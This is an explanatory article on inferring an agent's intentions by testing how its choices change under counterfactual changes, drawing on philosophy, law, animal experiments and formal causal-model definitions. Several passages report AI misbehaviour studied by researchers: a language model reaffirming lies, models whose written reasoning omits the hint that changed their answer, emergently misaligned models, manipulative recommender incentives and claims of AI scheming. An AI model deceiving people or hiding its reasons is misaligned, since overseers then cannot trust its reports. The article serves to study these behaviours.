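# Inferring an AI agent's intentions from how its choices change: the counterfactual test of intention

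## What it means to act with an intention

The counterfactual test of intention is a way to work out what an agent is trying to achieve by asking how its choice would change if circumstances were different. An agent here is anything that chooses between options, such as a person, a company or a computer program. Suppose Alice waters her plants, which makes them grow but also leaves a puddle on the floor. If the plants were sure to grow anyway, she would not water them. If the puddle were sure to appear anyway, she would still water them. So she waters the plants to make them grow, and the puddle is a side effect.

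In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) use the example of Alice's plants (though not the puddle) to introduce a test of intention: an agent acts in order to bring about an outcome if some other option would suit it just as well once that option secured the outcome too. The test is "counterfactual" because it involves supposing something contrary to fact, such as that the plants don't need water. Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner published a mathematically related test in 2018, which Ward and colleagues reworked with machine-learning systems in mind.

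### Three uses of one word

People use "intention" for at least three things, and the test concerns only one of them. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe distinguished the three on the first page of *Intention* (1957), the book that most later work responds to: intention for the future, intentional action, and the intention with which someone acts. Alice may intend to repot the ferns next spring, which is a plan. She waters the plants intentionally, rather than by accidentally knocking the can over. And she waters them with the intention of making them grow.

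An agent can have a plan before doing anything to carry it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) gives the example of someone who intends to write a book review but has not yet opened the book. That person has not yet taken any action whose purpose anyone could test.

Doing something intentionally is harder to distinguish from doing it for a purpose, and an example of Anscombe's shows why the difference matters. A man pumps water into a house. He learns that the water is poisoned but keeps pumping because it is his job. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he poisons the household intentionally, although he does not intend them any harm. Anscombe's own criterion implies that he does not poison them intentionally. It counts an action as intentional when a certain sort of "Why?" applies to it, and "I didn't care about that, I was only doing my job"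 is not the right sort of answer. The man's purpose is clear enough even if philosophers disagree about whether he poisons the household intentionally. If his employer paid him to stay at home, he would stay at home. If somebody else were certain to poison the household, he would still pump, because he would still want his wages.

Anscombe also gave a condition on acting for a purpose that comes close to a second form of the test. Someone who does one thing to make another happen cannot calmly accept that the other won't happen. Suppose a visitor points out to Alice that her plants are plastic. If she agrees and keeps watering, she was not watering them to make them grow. This is the removal version of the test, in which a change in circumstances stops the action from producing the outcome. In the guarantee version, with which the section began, the outcome would happen even if the agent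 chose another option, and the action's own effects stay the same.

### Ends, means and side effects

Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance. The fire also destroys Alice's car, as Bob knew it would. Ward and colleagues use this case to show how the test separates what an agent intends from what it merely foresees. If the insurer were going to pay Bob anyway, he would no longer want to start the fire, so he started it to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would want to start the fire just as much. The loss of the car is a side effect, an outcome that the agent foresees but does not act to bring about.

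Burning the garage is Bob's means of getting the cheque, and he intends it too, though it isn't his end. If lightning had been certain to burn the garage down that night, he could have stayed in bed and waited for the cheque. He may be sorry to lose the garage, but his regret doesn't make the burning a side effect. A surgeon who amputates a leg to save a life also intends the amputation, even if she hates having to do it. In AI safety, an outcome that an agent pursues because it helps to bring about something else is called an instrumental goal.

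Moral philosophers have argued over this distinction for centuries, mostly in debates about the doctrine of double effect. The doctrine, usually credited to Thomas Aquinas, holds that an agent may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of a good end when causing the same harm as a means would be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* repeats the standard example of two bomber pilots. One bombs a military target and foresees that civilians will die, while the other bombs civilians to break the enemy's will. The two raids may kill the same number of people, but if every civilian had left town the night before, only the first pilot would still have a reason to fly. Philosophers dispute whether this difference in purpose matters morally, but the test requires only that the difference exists.

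### Direct and oblique intent

Lawyers draw the line in much the same place but partly disregard it for serious crimes. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) surveys the English and American law. Direct intent covers what the agent aims at, including both ends and means. In a 1960 case, an English court found that a man who bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption had nonetheless intended to corrupt a public official. The outcome need not be likely. An assassin who tries a hopeless shot from a great distance and hits still intended to hit. Oblique intent, a term coined by Jeremy Bentham, covers the near-certain side effects of what the agent aims at. The textbook case is a man who puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. He does not act in order to kill the passengers, but he knows that they will almost certainly die if the bomb goes off. English juries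 may infer intention from such knowledge only if they are sure that death or serious injury was virtually certain and that the defendant realised it. The knowledge can then be enough for a murder conviction. The Model Penal Code, a template that many American states have adapted, similarly distinguishes acting "purposely" from acting "knowingly".

Ward and colleagues state that their test captures only direct intent. Under the test, the man with the bomb did not intend the deaths, because he would have wanted the plane destroyed even if the passengers had been sure to die some other way. A court would still hold him responsible for them. So a finding that an AI system did not act in order to cause some harm does not rule out that it knowingly caused the harm as a side effect. Ashton expects that when algorithms do things that would be crimes if a person did them, the harm will more often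 be a side effect than an aim. An algorithm with a single objective and no common sense may follow a policy that any human would reject as unforgivable.

### Causal models, interventions and policies

A little imagination is enough to apply the test to Alice, but applying it to a computer program requires a description of the situation that is exact enough to calculate with. Both formal versions of the test describe the situation with a causal model, which is a set of variables with equations that specify how each one depends on others.

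A variable is anything that could turn out in more than one way. Bob's case has four that matter: whether he lights the fire, whether the garage burns, whether the insurer pays, and whether the car is destroyed. Each of the last three has an equation. The garage burns if Bob lights the fire, and if the garage burns, the insurer pays and the car is destroyed. Lighting the fire has no equation because Bob decides whether to do it.

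The model also needs a utility, a number for how good the result is from the agent's point of view. Suppose the payout is worth 10 to Bob, the garage is worth 4, and Alice's car is worth nothing to him. Lighting the fire then gains him 10 and costs him 4, which comes to 6. Leaving the garage alone comes to 0. (Where chance plays a part, the relevant figure is expected utility, the average over the possible results weighted by their probabilities.)

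An intervention is a change from outside that sets a variable, or replaces the rule that determines it, while the rest of the model stays as it was. With interventions the three verdicts on Bob become sums:

- Set the payout to "paid", whatever Bob does. Leaving the garage alone is now worth 10, which beats 6. Bob lit the fire to get the payout.
- Set the car to "destroyed", whatever Bob does. Leaving the garage alone is still worth 0. Bob did not light the fire to destroy the car.
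- Set the garage to "burnt", whatever Bob does. If he stays in bed he loses the garage and gets the money, which comes to 6, exactly what he gets from lighting the fire himself. "Just as good" is all that the test requires, so Bob intended the garage to burn.

Most agents of interest respond to what they observe, and many make a long sequence of choices. A policy is a rule that specifies what the agent does in each situation it may observe. Bob's policy might be to light the fire on the first still night when the neighbours are away, and otherwise to wait. With a program that plays a video game, we usually want to know what its whole policy is for, since a single button press rarely reveals much.

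A causal model can represent the world as the agent believes it to be or the world as it is. For Bob, who is right about everything relevant, the two are the same. When an agent is mistaken, they differ, and it matters a great deal which one the observer has modeled.

### Why not just ask?

The obvious way to find out what a person intended is to ask them. Anscombe considered why we suppose a man to be the sole authority on his own intentions, and whether he can settle what they are just by saying so. Courts do not let a defendant settle the question that way. In an English murder trial that Ashton quotes, the judge told the jury that they "cannot take the top of a man's head off" and look inside, and that they had to go by what he did, what he said and all the circumstances.

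The case for looking past self-reports is stronger with language models, the systems behind chatbots. In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) told the model GPT-3.5 to answer questions falsely and then asked it follow-up questions. It reaffirmed the false answer more than 80% of the time, although nobody had told it to. Self-reports can also mislead when nobody has asked for lies. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) describe experiments in which researchers gave models a hint about the answer to a test question. The models frequently switched to the hinted answer, but their written reasoning acknowledged the hint in only 20 to 30% of cases, so anyone relying on that reasoning would usually have been wrong about why the answer changed.

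A model's self-reports can be informative. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) describes putting questions like "what would you aim to do if nobody were watching?" to models that had become broadly harmful through further training. As the title indicates, the models' accounts of themselves shifted when researchers realigned them, which is evidence that the answers track something about the models. But such answers don't help an observer much in working out what a particular action was for.

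Ashton is hopeful that an observer could learn a system's aims by examining its internals, because algorithms, unlike defendants, can be inspected. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) are more guarded in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, because a language model's picture of the world is implicit in its workings and nobody can readily extract it. Knowing what the developers trained a system to maximise isn't enough to establish its aims either. A recommender system rewarded when people keep watching has an incentive to change their tastes, but with too little data or training it may never act on that incentive.

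That leaves behaviour, but people are bad at judging purposes just by watching it. The philosopher Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to say someone caused a result intentionally when they disapprove of the result. Summerfield and colleagues give the example of researchers in the 1960s and 1970s who believed they had taught sign language to apes. One of them, Herb Terrace, later reviewed the videos of his chimpanzee, Nim, and discovered that the trainers had been cueing the signs without realising it. Summerfield and colleagues see the same reliance on anecdote in research on whether AI systems scheme against their developers, and they ask for proper control conditions. A counterfactual test provides such a control by keeping the system and the scene the same and changing one outcome.

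### Avoiding the word "intends"

Researchers have often avoided the word "intention", and Ward and colleagues give several examples. Pacchiardi and colleagues define a lie as a wrong answer to a question that the model otherwise answers correctly. They leave out the usual requirement of an intention to deceive because intention is "not clearly defined for LLMs". Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warns that loaded words such as "knows" and "believes" encourage people to see these systems as more human than they are. Under a definition from Carroll and colleagues, a manipulative system "acts as if it were pursuing an incentive", but Ward and colleagues object that it isn't clear what this means.

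That last example is a little unfair, because *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) quotes the definition at greater length, and the full wording refers to an incentive to change a person "intentionally and covertly". The definition therefore already included intention. In the published version of their paper, Carroll and colleagues also define a system as having intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. But they concede that there is no consensus on what it takes to understand a system that way, which is roughly Ward and colleagues' complaint.

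Leaving intention out creates problems. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, admit that more precise substitutes for everyday mental words often make prose clumsy. More seriously, a definition of manipulation that doesn't mention intent would include some behavior that most people would call an accident. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a system that tries actions at random during training and happens, once, to hit on a manipulative one.

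Recent work tends to keep words like "belief" and "intends" but tie them to measurements. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) uses "belief" and "preference" purely as descriptions of measured behaviour and internal representations. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, checked whether a single number inferred from a model's outputs, which they read as its degree of belief, could predict its responses to new prompts. They concluded that highly capable models are usefully described as holding beliefs. Ward and colleagues had already defined "intends" so that an observer can check whether an agent intends an outcome by fixing that outcome and watching whether the agent's choices change. Some philosophers will still doubt that a machine has intentions in any deeper sense.

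## Persisting when blocked and stopping when satisfied as signs of a goal

Psychologists were inferring goals from changes in behaviour long before anyone wrote down the counterfactual test. In his 1890 psychology textbook, William James compared Romeo with iron filings drawn to a magnet. If someone covers the magnet with a card, the filings press against the card forever. If someone builds a wall between Romeo and Juliet, he climbs it. Romeo keeps the same end and changes his path as needed, while the filings reach the magnet only if nothing blocks their fixed path. James took pursuing ends and choosing the means to them as the mark of a mind.

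James drew some of his evidence from headless frogs. If an experimenter puts acid on the right knee of one, it wipes the acid off with its right foot. If the experimenter then amputates that foot, the frog will often use its left foot instead. Eduard Pflüger and George Henry Lewes argued that a mere mechanism would not do this, just as the trigger for an empty barrel of a double-barrelled gun doesn't fire the other barrel. James left open whether they were right. Most people would now hesitate to credit a headless frog with a purpose, and if they are right to hesitate, finding a second way to reach a result doesn't prove that a purpose is present.

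### When an agent may give up

Edward Tolman, who studied rats in mazes, called behaviour purposive if the animal persisted until it reached its goal and learned better ways of getting there (1932). Fritz Heider, who studied how people explain one another's actions, called the same pattern of many routes to one end "equifinality" (1958). A walker on a mountain path can escape a falling stone by stepping aside, but this doesn't help for long if an enemy is throwing the stones, because the enemy will aim again.

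The philosopher Michael Bratman made persistence part of what an intention does. On his account (1987), someone with an intention has to work out the means, rules out other plans that would get in the way, and keeps track of whether the attempt is succeeding, trying again if it isn't. This helps to separate aims from side effects. In the case of the two bomber pilots from the debate over double effect, if the civilians flee to the next valley during the flight, the pilot who means to kill them will change course, while the pilot who is after the military target won't, even if he was sure that they would die.

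Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention Is Choice with Commitment*, turned Bratman's account into formal logic, partly so that engineers could use it to specify artificial agents. They built intention out of what they called a persistent goal. An agent has a persistent goal to bring about an outcome when three conditions hold:

- It believes that the outcome is not true yet.
- It has chosen that the outcome be true later.
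- It will not drop that choice until it believes either that the outcome has come true or that it never will.

*Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) describes such an agent as fanatically committed. Cohen and Levesque also allow a milder commitment, which ends when the agent's reason for it no longer holds. For example, a traveller looking for a taxi to the airport can stop looking when the airline cancels her flight, even if plenty of taxis are available.

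These conditions govern when an agent may drop a goal, whereas the counterfactual test concerns when it would drop an action. If Alice hears that a neighbour is certain to water her plants tonight, she can put down the watering can, even though she still has the persistent goal of getting the plants watered because they haven't been watered yet.

Persistence is also a poor measure of how much an agent wants something, because it partly reflects stubbornness. A person who searches for a lost umbrella for an hour and then buys another was still trying to find it, just like someone who searches all week.

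### Four changes an observer can make

Changes other than blocking an agent's way can also reveal its goal. Suppose Alice wants her plants to live, and watering them is a small chore she doesn't otherwise care about.

| Change | Example | What Alice does |
|---|---|---|
| Block the present route | The watering can breaks | Finds a jug |
| Open another route | A shop offers her self-watering pots | Switches, if the pots are less trouble |
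| Secure the outcome whatever she does | A neighbour will water the plants every day regardless | Stops watering |
| Stop the action from producing the outcome | Someone replaces the plants with plastic ones | Stops watering |

The broken can is an obstacle, like James's wall. If Alice fetches a jug instead, she wasn't just in the habit of picking up the can. But fetching the jug doesn't show which result she wants, because a new method often has the same side effects as the old one. Watering with a jug leaves a puddle on the floor too.

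Simple machines also get round obstacles. If someone opens a window in winter, a thermostat runs the heating for longer, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett was willing to say that a thermostat wants the room to be at a certain temperature. Bennett set a stricter standard in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. He thought it was worth attributing goals to an animal that seeks food in many different ways, in response to different things it senses, when physiology alone gives no reason to group those ways together. A thermostat flips one switch in response to one kind of input, and a description of the switch covers everything it does.

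Giving an agent another way to get a result can separate results that used to come together. Self-watering pots keep the plants alive and the floor dry, so if Alice switches to them, she wasn't trying to make the puddle. If she doesn't switch, the reason is less clear. She may think the pots are too expensive, or not trust them.

The neighbour who waters the plants regardless illustrates the guarantee version of the test. The inference depends on the action having some drawback for the agent, since an agent that loses nothing by acting may carry on after the outcome is safe. Having to work for food does seem to be a drawback for most rats. Hothersall, Huey and Thatcher (1973), in *The preference of rats for free or response-produced food*, found that most, though not all, preferred free food to food they had to press a lever for.

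Replacing the plants with plastic ones is the removal version of the test. Removal resembles blocking, and the same event can serve as both, but the observer checks whether the agent takes up a new action after a block and whether it gives up the old one after a removal.

The test works only if Alice knows about the change before she chooses. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues distinguish changes an agent can adapt its policy to from changes it can't. If the neighbour secretly waters the plants, Alice will keep watering them, and we would be wrong to conclude that she isn't doing it for the plants. Bennett (1991) argued in *How to read minds in behavior* that we need to know an animal's beliefs to infer its wants from its behaviour, and its wants to infer its beliefs.

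### When the guarantee and removal versions disagree

Simple algebra shows why the guarantee and removal versions usually give the same answer. Suppose the outcome is worth *v* to the agent, and everything else about the action, including the effort, is worth *r*. Acting is then worth *v* + *r*, and doing nothing is worth 0.

- **Guarantee:** acting is still worth *v* + *r*, but doing nothing is now worth *v*.
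- **Removal:** acting is now worth only *r*, and doing nothing is still worth 0.

In both versions the agent stops if *r* is negative and carries on if *r* is positive. For the payout from Bob's fire, *r* is −4 (the lost garage), so he would also stay in bed if the insurer were going to reject his claim. For the destruction of Alice's car, *r* is 6, so he lights the fire either way.

The guarantee version works only if the outcome's value doesn't depend on what else happens. Suppose Carol drives to a shop to buy a tent and its poles, which are useless without each other. If a friend gives her the tent, she still drives to the shop, because she needs the poles. The guarantee version therefore wrongly implies that she wasn't going there to get a tent. The removal version gives the right answer, because she would stay at home if the shop had run out of tents.

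The disagreement can also go the other way. Dan sends one message asking both Erin and Frank to feed his cat, though either would be enough. If Erin were going to feed the cat anyway, Dan wouldn't send the message, so the guarantee version implies that he sent it to get Erin to feed the cat. If Erin were away, he would still send it and rely on Frank, so the removal version implies that he didn't send it for that purpose.

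The test is easy to correct for Carol's case by guaranteeing the tent and the poles together, since she would stay at home if she were sure of having both. A test that guarantees only one outcome at a time can miss what an agent is trying to do.

### Rats that get the food anyway

A rat can learn only from experience that its food is guaranteed, and the procedure for this is called contingency degradation. In *The effect of contingency upon the appetitive conditioning of free-operant behavior*, Hammond (1980) set the chance of a reward second by second for 57 rats that pressed a lever for water. One probability applied if the rat pressed during that second, and another if it didn't. When the two are equal, pressing makes no difference to how much water the rat gets.

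*A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* describes a typical modern design. The first press in any second has a 1-in-20 chance of producing a food pellet, and a second without a press has the same chance. Pressing still works as well as before, but food is now just as likely without it, which makes this design very close to the guarantee version. According to the review *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*, animals in such experiments typically press less.

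Some experiments make both changes at once. In a study of mice, *Striatal Acetylcholine Dip-Rebound Is Induced by Direct-Pathway Neurons and Encode Action-Outcome Contingency* (2026), pressing stopped producing food, and food instead arrived at random about every 80 seconds. By the eighth day the mice were pressing significantly less than on the first, but they went to the food tray just as often, so they evidently still wanted the food. It is less clear why they pressed less, because a mere habit would also fade once pressing no longer brought food. The 1-in-20 design is better in this respect because presses are still rewarded.

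An animal given free food may stop working for it just because it is full. Experimenters control for this by using two kinds of reward. In *Controlling one's world*, primates touched a screen to earn juice. In one session the free juice was the same as the juice they could earn, and in another it was different. Either would quench their thirst, but only the matching juice made touching the screen pointless. If responding falls more when the juices match, fullness isn't a good explanation.

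A harder problem is that animals may not realise that the food is free. B. F. Skinner gave pigeons five seconds' access to food every 15 seconds regardless of what they did, and nearly every bird developed some stereotyped routine, as Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) recount. Skinner thought that a bird happened to be doing something when the food arrived, did it more often as a result, and was therefore more likely to be doing it when food next arrived. If he was right, food kept the routines going, even though an observer who saw them continue might conclude that they had nothing to do with food.

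People can also fail to adjust their behavior when they understand the situation. In *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation*, participants pressed a space bar for rewards of 25p in two-minute blocks, and after each block they judged how far their pressing had caused the rewards. As the title indicates, the behavior of people with the disorder did not match what they knew about the link between pressing and reward. Carrying on after the outcome is safe may be a compulsion, and is weak evidence of what the person wants.

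### Rats that no longer want the food

Outcome devaluation makes the food less attractive without changing the lever. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes a 1981 experiment in which Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. They then put some of the rats off the pellets by making them ill with an injection of lithium chloride whenever they had eaten some. Other rats got the pellets and the illness at separate times. When the rats returned to the lever, those that had learned to dislike the pellets pressed it less than the others.

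The experimenters gave no pellets during this final test, because rats that received pellets they now found disgusting could have learned from scratch to leave the lever alone. Without pellets, a rat can cut back only by combining two things it already knows: that the lever produced pellets, and that it no longer likes them. A rat that presses out of habit whenever it sees a lever would keep pressing. Long training seems to produce such habits. According to *Investigating habits*, the animals that cut back are those whose training stopped soon after they had mastered the task.

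Balleine and colleagues' own experiments show how hard these results can be to interpret. They trained 16 thirsty rats to pull a chain and then press a lever, or the reverse, for sugar water. After a single session with the sugar water, eight rats received lithium chloride immediately and eight received it six hours later, too late to do much to put them off it. The next day both groups had a 30-minute test with no sugar water. The rats injected immediately did the last action in the sequence much less than the delayed group, but did the first action just as much.

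That is odd if the rats were working for the sugar, because the opening action had no other use. In a second experiment, rats that tasted the sugar again after the illness did cut back on the opening action. Balleine and colleagues suggest that a Pavlovian process, a reaction to cues associated with food, like the salivating of Pavlov's dogs, influences the action nearest the reward. The earlier action depends on how much the rat has learned to value the sugar by tasting it. So a rat may cut back without weighing the outcome, or carry on because it hasn't yet discovered that it dislikes the sugar.

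Hunger has the same complication. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* explains that rats trained to press for food when hungry don't immediately press less when they are full. They press less only after they have eaten the food while full.

In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, Heyes and Dickinson (1995) defend a criterion they first proposed in 1990 for explaining an animal's action by its intentions. Experiments must show that the action depends on both a desire for the outcome and a belief that the action will produce it, so a rat getting food in a way that looks sensible is not enough. Devaluing the outcome tests for the desire, and changing what the action produces tests for the belief.

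One of their examples of behaviour that fails is a pigeon pecking at a light that had always come before food. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever the bird pecked. When the pecking died away, the light began to signal food again, and the pigeon went back to pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials.

Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff had objected to an earlier case, in which chicks kept approaching a food bowl although this usually lost them the food. The chicks still reached the food about 30% of the time, and perhaps that was enough to sustain a belief that approaching works. Heyes and Dickinson reply that this can't explain the pigeon's cycle, because the pigeon resumed pecking after getting food by *not* pecking, and no sensible belief about what pecking achieves would make it do that.

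I find no such easy reply to Allen and Bekoff's broader objection that no single experiment can settle whether an animal has a given belief.

 

Heyes and Dickinson concede that if an animal's behaviour doesn't change, the experimenter may have changed the wrong thing, as when someone makes a rat thirsty and expects it to work harder for a sugar solution that it has never drunk while thirsty. But they insist that there must be some conditions under which scientists would give up an explanation in terms of purposes. Otherwise scientists could also explain sunflowers turning towards the sun that way. They also give a good reason to intervene rather than just watch. Evolution fits animals to their usual surroundings, so even mindless behaviour will look rational there. An experimenter can tell it from purposeful behaviour only by changing what the animal's actions lead to.

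### Apes that ask until they get what they want

Gesture researchers look for persistence and stopping in the same experiment. Their criteria come from work on human infants, who count as communicating intentionally if they keep trying when an attempt fails (persistence) and try something different (elaboration). Roberts (2014), in *Chimpanzees modify intentional gestures*, describes an ape as persisting until it reaches its goal or has clearly failed. This is close to Cohen and Levesque's rule for dropping a persistent goal.

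Leavens, Russell and Hopkins (2005), in *Intentionality as Measured in the Persistence and Elaboration of Communication by Chimpanzees*, showed 29 chimpanzees a banana and some commercial primate chow, which they like much less. The experimenter then handed over the whole banana, half of it, or the chow. The chimpanzees kept gesturing, and varied their gestures, unless they got the whole banana. Since chow didn't satisfy them, Leavens and colleagues concluded that the chimpanzees had been asking for the banana in particular.

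Erica Cartmill and Richard Byrne adapted the design for orangutans. An orangutan that received half of the food it wanted tended to repeat the gestures it had already used, while one that received the wrong food switched to different gestures. This pattern is more informative than persistence alone, because the orangutans' response depended on how well the previous attempt had worked.

The main rival explanation is arousal. An animal that doesn't get its banana may become agitated and gesture more, without any idea of what the gestures will achieve. Some male birds keep up a courtship display until the female mates or leaves, which looks like persistence, but they may just be excited and repeating a fixed routine. Eleuteri, Bates and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating intentionality in elephant gestural communication*, argue that such explanations become less plausible when an animal uses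 a large set of signals flexibly across many situations.

Researchers tested 17 elephants in Zimbabwe with a tray of apples and an empty tray, both out of reach. After 40 seconds the experimenter gave the elephant all the remaining apples, just one apple, or the empty tray, and then waited another 40 seconds. The elephants made 313 gestures of 38 types. When the experimenter walked away, only one elephant gestured, and only once. Walking away is a removal test because a gesture can't get an elephant an apple when nobody is there to see it.

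The other results were mixed. Elephants that got one apple gestured more afterwards than elephants that got them all, as one would expect if they wanted the rest. But elephants that got the empty tray gestured no more than those that got all the apples, although they used more new gestures. The elephants also did not stop gesturing completely once they had taken every apple.

Eleuteri and colleagues offer explanations for both surprises. The elephants' handlers discourage begging, so an empty tray may have looked like a refusal. And the elephants could probably smell the apples for later trials, which were in a hut or car about 50 metres away. If so, their goal had not been fully met. Both explanations are plausible, but they rest on guesses about what the elephants believed. Repeating the trials with no spare apples nearby would test the second explanation.

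## The first formal definition: fix the outcome and compare the alternatives

Carol's tent and poles showed that a test may have to guarantee several outcomes at once, so a formal definition has to settle which sets of outcomes to guarantee and which of the agent's other options to compare with its choice. *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) presents an early attempt by psychologists who wanted to explain how people judge one another's actions. The paper studies the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. A bystander, Hank, can throw a switch to divert the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one man instead.

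### Removing parts of a diagram

They represented Hank's choice as an influence diagram, which is a causal model that marks decisions and payoffs separately from everything else. Arrows run from the switch to the track the trolley takes, then to who gets hit, who dies, and how much each result matters to Hank. If he values every life at 1, throwing the switch gains him 5 and loses him 1. Doing anything other than the default, leaving the switch alone, also subtracts a small amount.

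Under this definition, an intention is a set of nodes in the diagram, with the values Hank foresees for them. Removing the set must change his best policy, and removing any smaller set must not. If we delete the man on the side track, Hank still throws the switch, but if we delete the five people on the main track, he has no reason to. So he threw the switch to save the five, and the man's death was a side effect.

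The definition covers whole plans as well as single actions. Suppose one man is on the main track and five are on the side track. One switch sends the trolley onto the side track, and a second sends it from there onto an empty track. Hank's best policy is to throw both switches, so his intention includes the second throw and the survival of all six people, even though the first throw by itself looks like an attempt to kill five.

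Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, found "removing" a node ambiguous and reworded the definition so that the node can no longer take the value the agent foresaw, which makes it a removal version of the test. Kleiman-Weiner's (2018) doctoral thesis, *Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence*, describes the nodes as "fixed", which suggests the guarantee version. When the agent's payoffs simply add up, as they do for Hank, both readings give the same answer.

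### What people thought Hank was trying to do

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues modeled how an observer who sees Hank throw the switch guesses what he wants. Their model generates many possible Hanks. Most want everyone to live, a few want somebody dead, and a little over half care more about their family than about strangers. The model discards every Hank who would have left the switch alone. The predicted probability that Hank acted in order to kill the man is the share of the remaining Hanks whose intention includes the man's death.

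Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compared these predictions with the judgments of 100 online participants. Across 11 set-ups, each track held one, two or five strangers, or Hank's brother. The participants said whether Hank threw the switch "in order to kill" whoever was on the side track, and whether he threw it in order not to kill whoever was on the main track. In every set-up, they were more inclined to think he was trying to save people than to kill them. They suspected him of trying to kill most often when throwing the switch killed at least as many people as it saved, or when it sent the trolley into his brother. The correlation between the predictions and the average answers was 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect match.

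The thesis adds three larger studies, with 645 participants and 58 dilemmas in total. In one dilemma, Hank owned the train company, and equipment that would cost over 20 million dollars to replace was on the tracks. When he diverted the trolley away from one man and the equipment and into five men, participants mostly thought he was trying to save the equipment, rather than to save the one man or kill the five.

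Kleiman-Weiner also tried a rival model that simply added up features of each scene, such as the number of people on each track. It had 96 adjustable parameters, while the model based on intentions had four. He fitted both models to half of the data and used them to predict the other half. The correlation between predictions and data was 0.71 for the rival and 0.94 for his own model.

This is good evidence that people work out what someone was trying to do by asking what that person must value. It is weaker evidence for the counterfactual rule, because much of the rule's purpose is to tell a harmful means from a harmful side effect. Participants never had to do that, since nobody's death helped to save anyone else in any of these layouts.

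### Louis and the bomb

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, expressed the idea in the kind of causal model that computer scientists use to define causes. They start roughly from the removal version of the test, then give a case in which it fails.

Louis plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus is about to have lunch with Sibella. He wants both of them dead and values each death at 50. Suppose that planting the bomb has a value of −10 for him. (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner value going to jail at −200, so a 1-in-20 chance of jail would be equally bad.) If either Rufus or Sibella were wearing a bomb-proof vest, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill the other. So the removal version, applied to one death at a time, implies that he didn't intend to kill anybody.

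Their solution is to guarantee sets of outcomes:

| Deaths that will happen anyway | Value of not planting | Value of planting |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 90 |
| Rufus's | 50 | 90 |
| Sibella's | 50 | 90 |
| Both | 100 | 90 |

Louis would leave the bomb at home only if both deaths were going to happen anyway, so he intended both.

The general definition needs a little notation. Let *a* be the action the agent takes, and REF(*a*) the reference set, which contains the other actions we compare it with. Let *U*(*a*) be the expected utility of *a*. Let *U*(*b*, *S*) be the expected utility of doing *b* instead, when the variables in the set *S* nevertheless take the values that *a* would have given them. The agent intends to affect the variables in *O* by doing *a* if there is a set *O′* that contains *O* and meets two conditions:

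- *U*(*a*) ≤ max *U*(*b*, *O′*)
- *U*(*a*) > max *U*(*b*, *S*) for every set *S* that we can get by removing one or more members from *O′*

Each maximum is over the actions *b* in REF(*a*). In words, some alternative becomes at least as good as the actual choice once the variables in *O′* take the values that the choice would give them, and no smaller set is enough (the minimality condition).

The minimality condition excludes side effects from what an agent intends. Suppose Louis values Rufus's death at 100 and doesn't care about Sibella. Guaranteeing Rufus's death makes not planting worth 100, which is more than the 90 he gets from planting. Guaranteeing both deaths also makes not planting worth 100, but Rufus's death is enough on its own, so the pair doesn't count as intended. Without the condition, Louis would also count as intending to kill Sibella and break the plates.

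Changing the numbers shows how the definition treats mixed motives. If planting the bomb reduced Louis's utility by 60 instead of 10, planting it would be worth 40, and guaranteeing either death would be enough to stop him. Each death would then form a minimal set by itself, so he would still intend both. But suppose he values Rufus's death at 95 and Sibella's at 5, and planting the bomb again reduces his utility by 10. Guaranteeing Rufus's death makes staying at home worth 95, against 90 for planting the bomb, so Sibella's death no longer counts as intended, although Louis welcomes it. That seems reasonable, because he wouldn't have planted a bomb to kill only her.

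The definition also works when the agent is unsure what will happen. Say the bomb has only a 50% chance of going off, and Louis values the two deaths at 50 each. Planting it is now worth 40 to him. Fixing a death at the value it would have if he planted the bomb means that the victim dies in exactly the cases where the bomb would have gone off. If Louis stays at home, fixing one death this way is worth 25 to him and fixing both is worth 50, so both must still be fixed to make staying at home at least as good as planting the bomb.

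### Which alternatives to compare with

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner don't always use the obvious reference set, which is everything else the agent could have done. They explain why with the example of Daniel, a philanthropist. Program 1 would support 5 schools and 4 clinics, and Program 2 would support 2 schools and 5 clinics. Each school or clinic is worth 1 to him, and running either program costs 1. He chooses Program 1, which is worth 8 after the cost.

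| What Daniel is guaranteed | Program 2 | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 0 |
| 5 schools | 9 | 5 |
| 4 clinics | 5 | 4 |
| 5 schools and 4 clinics | 8 | 9 |

If the reference set includes Program 2, guaranteeing the schools is enough, because Program 2 would then be worth 9. Guaranteeing the clinics isn't enough, so the definition implies that Daniel intended to support only the schools. If the reference set contains only doing nothing, neither guarantee is enough by itself, so it implies that he intended to support both.

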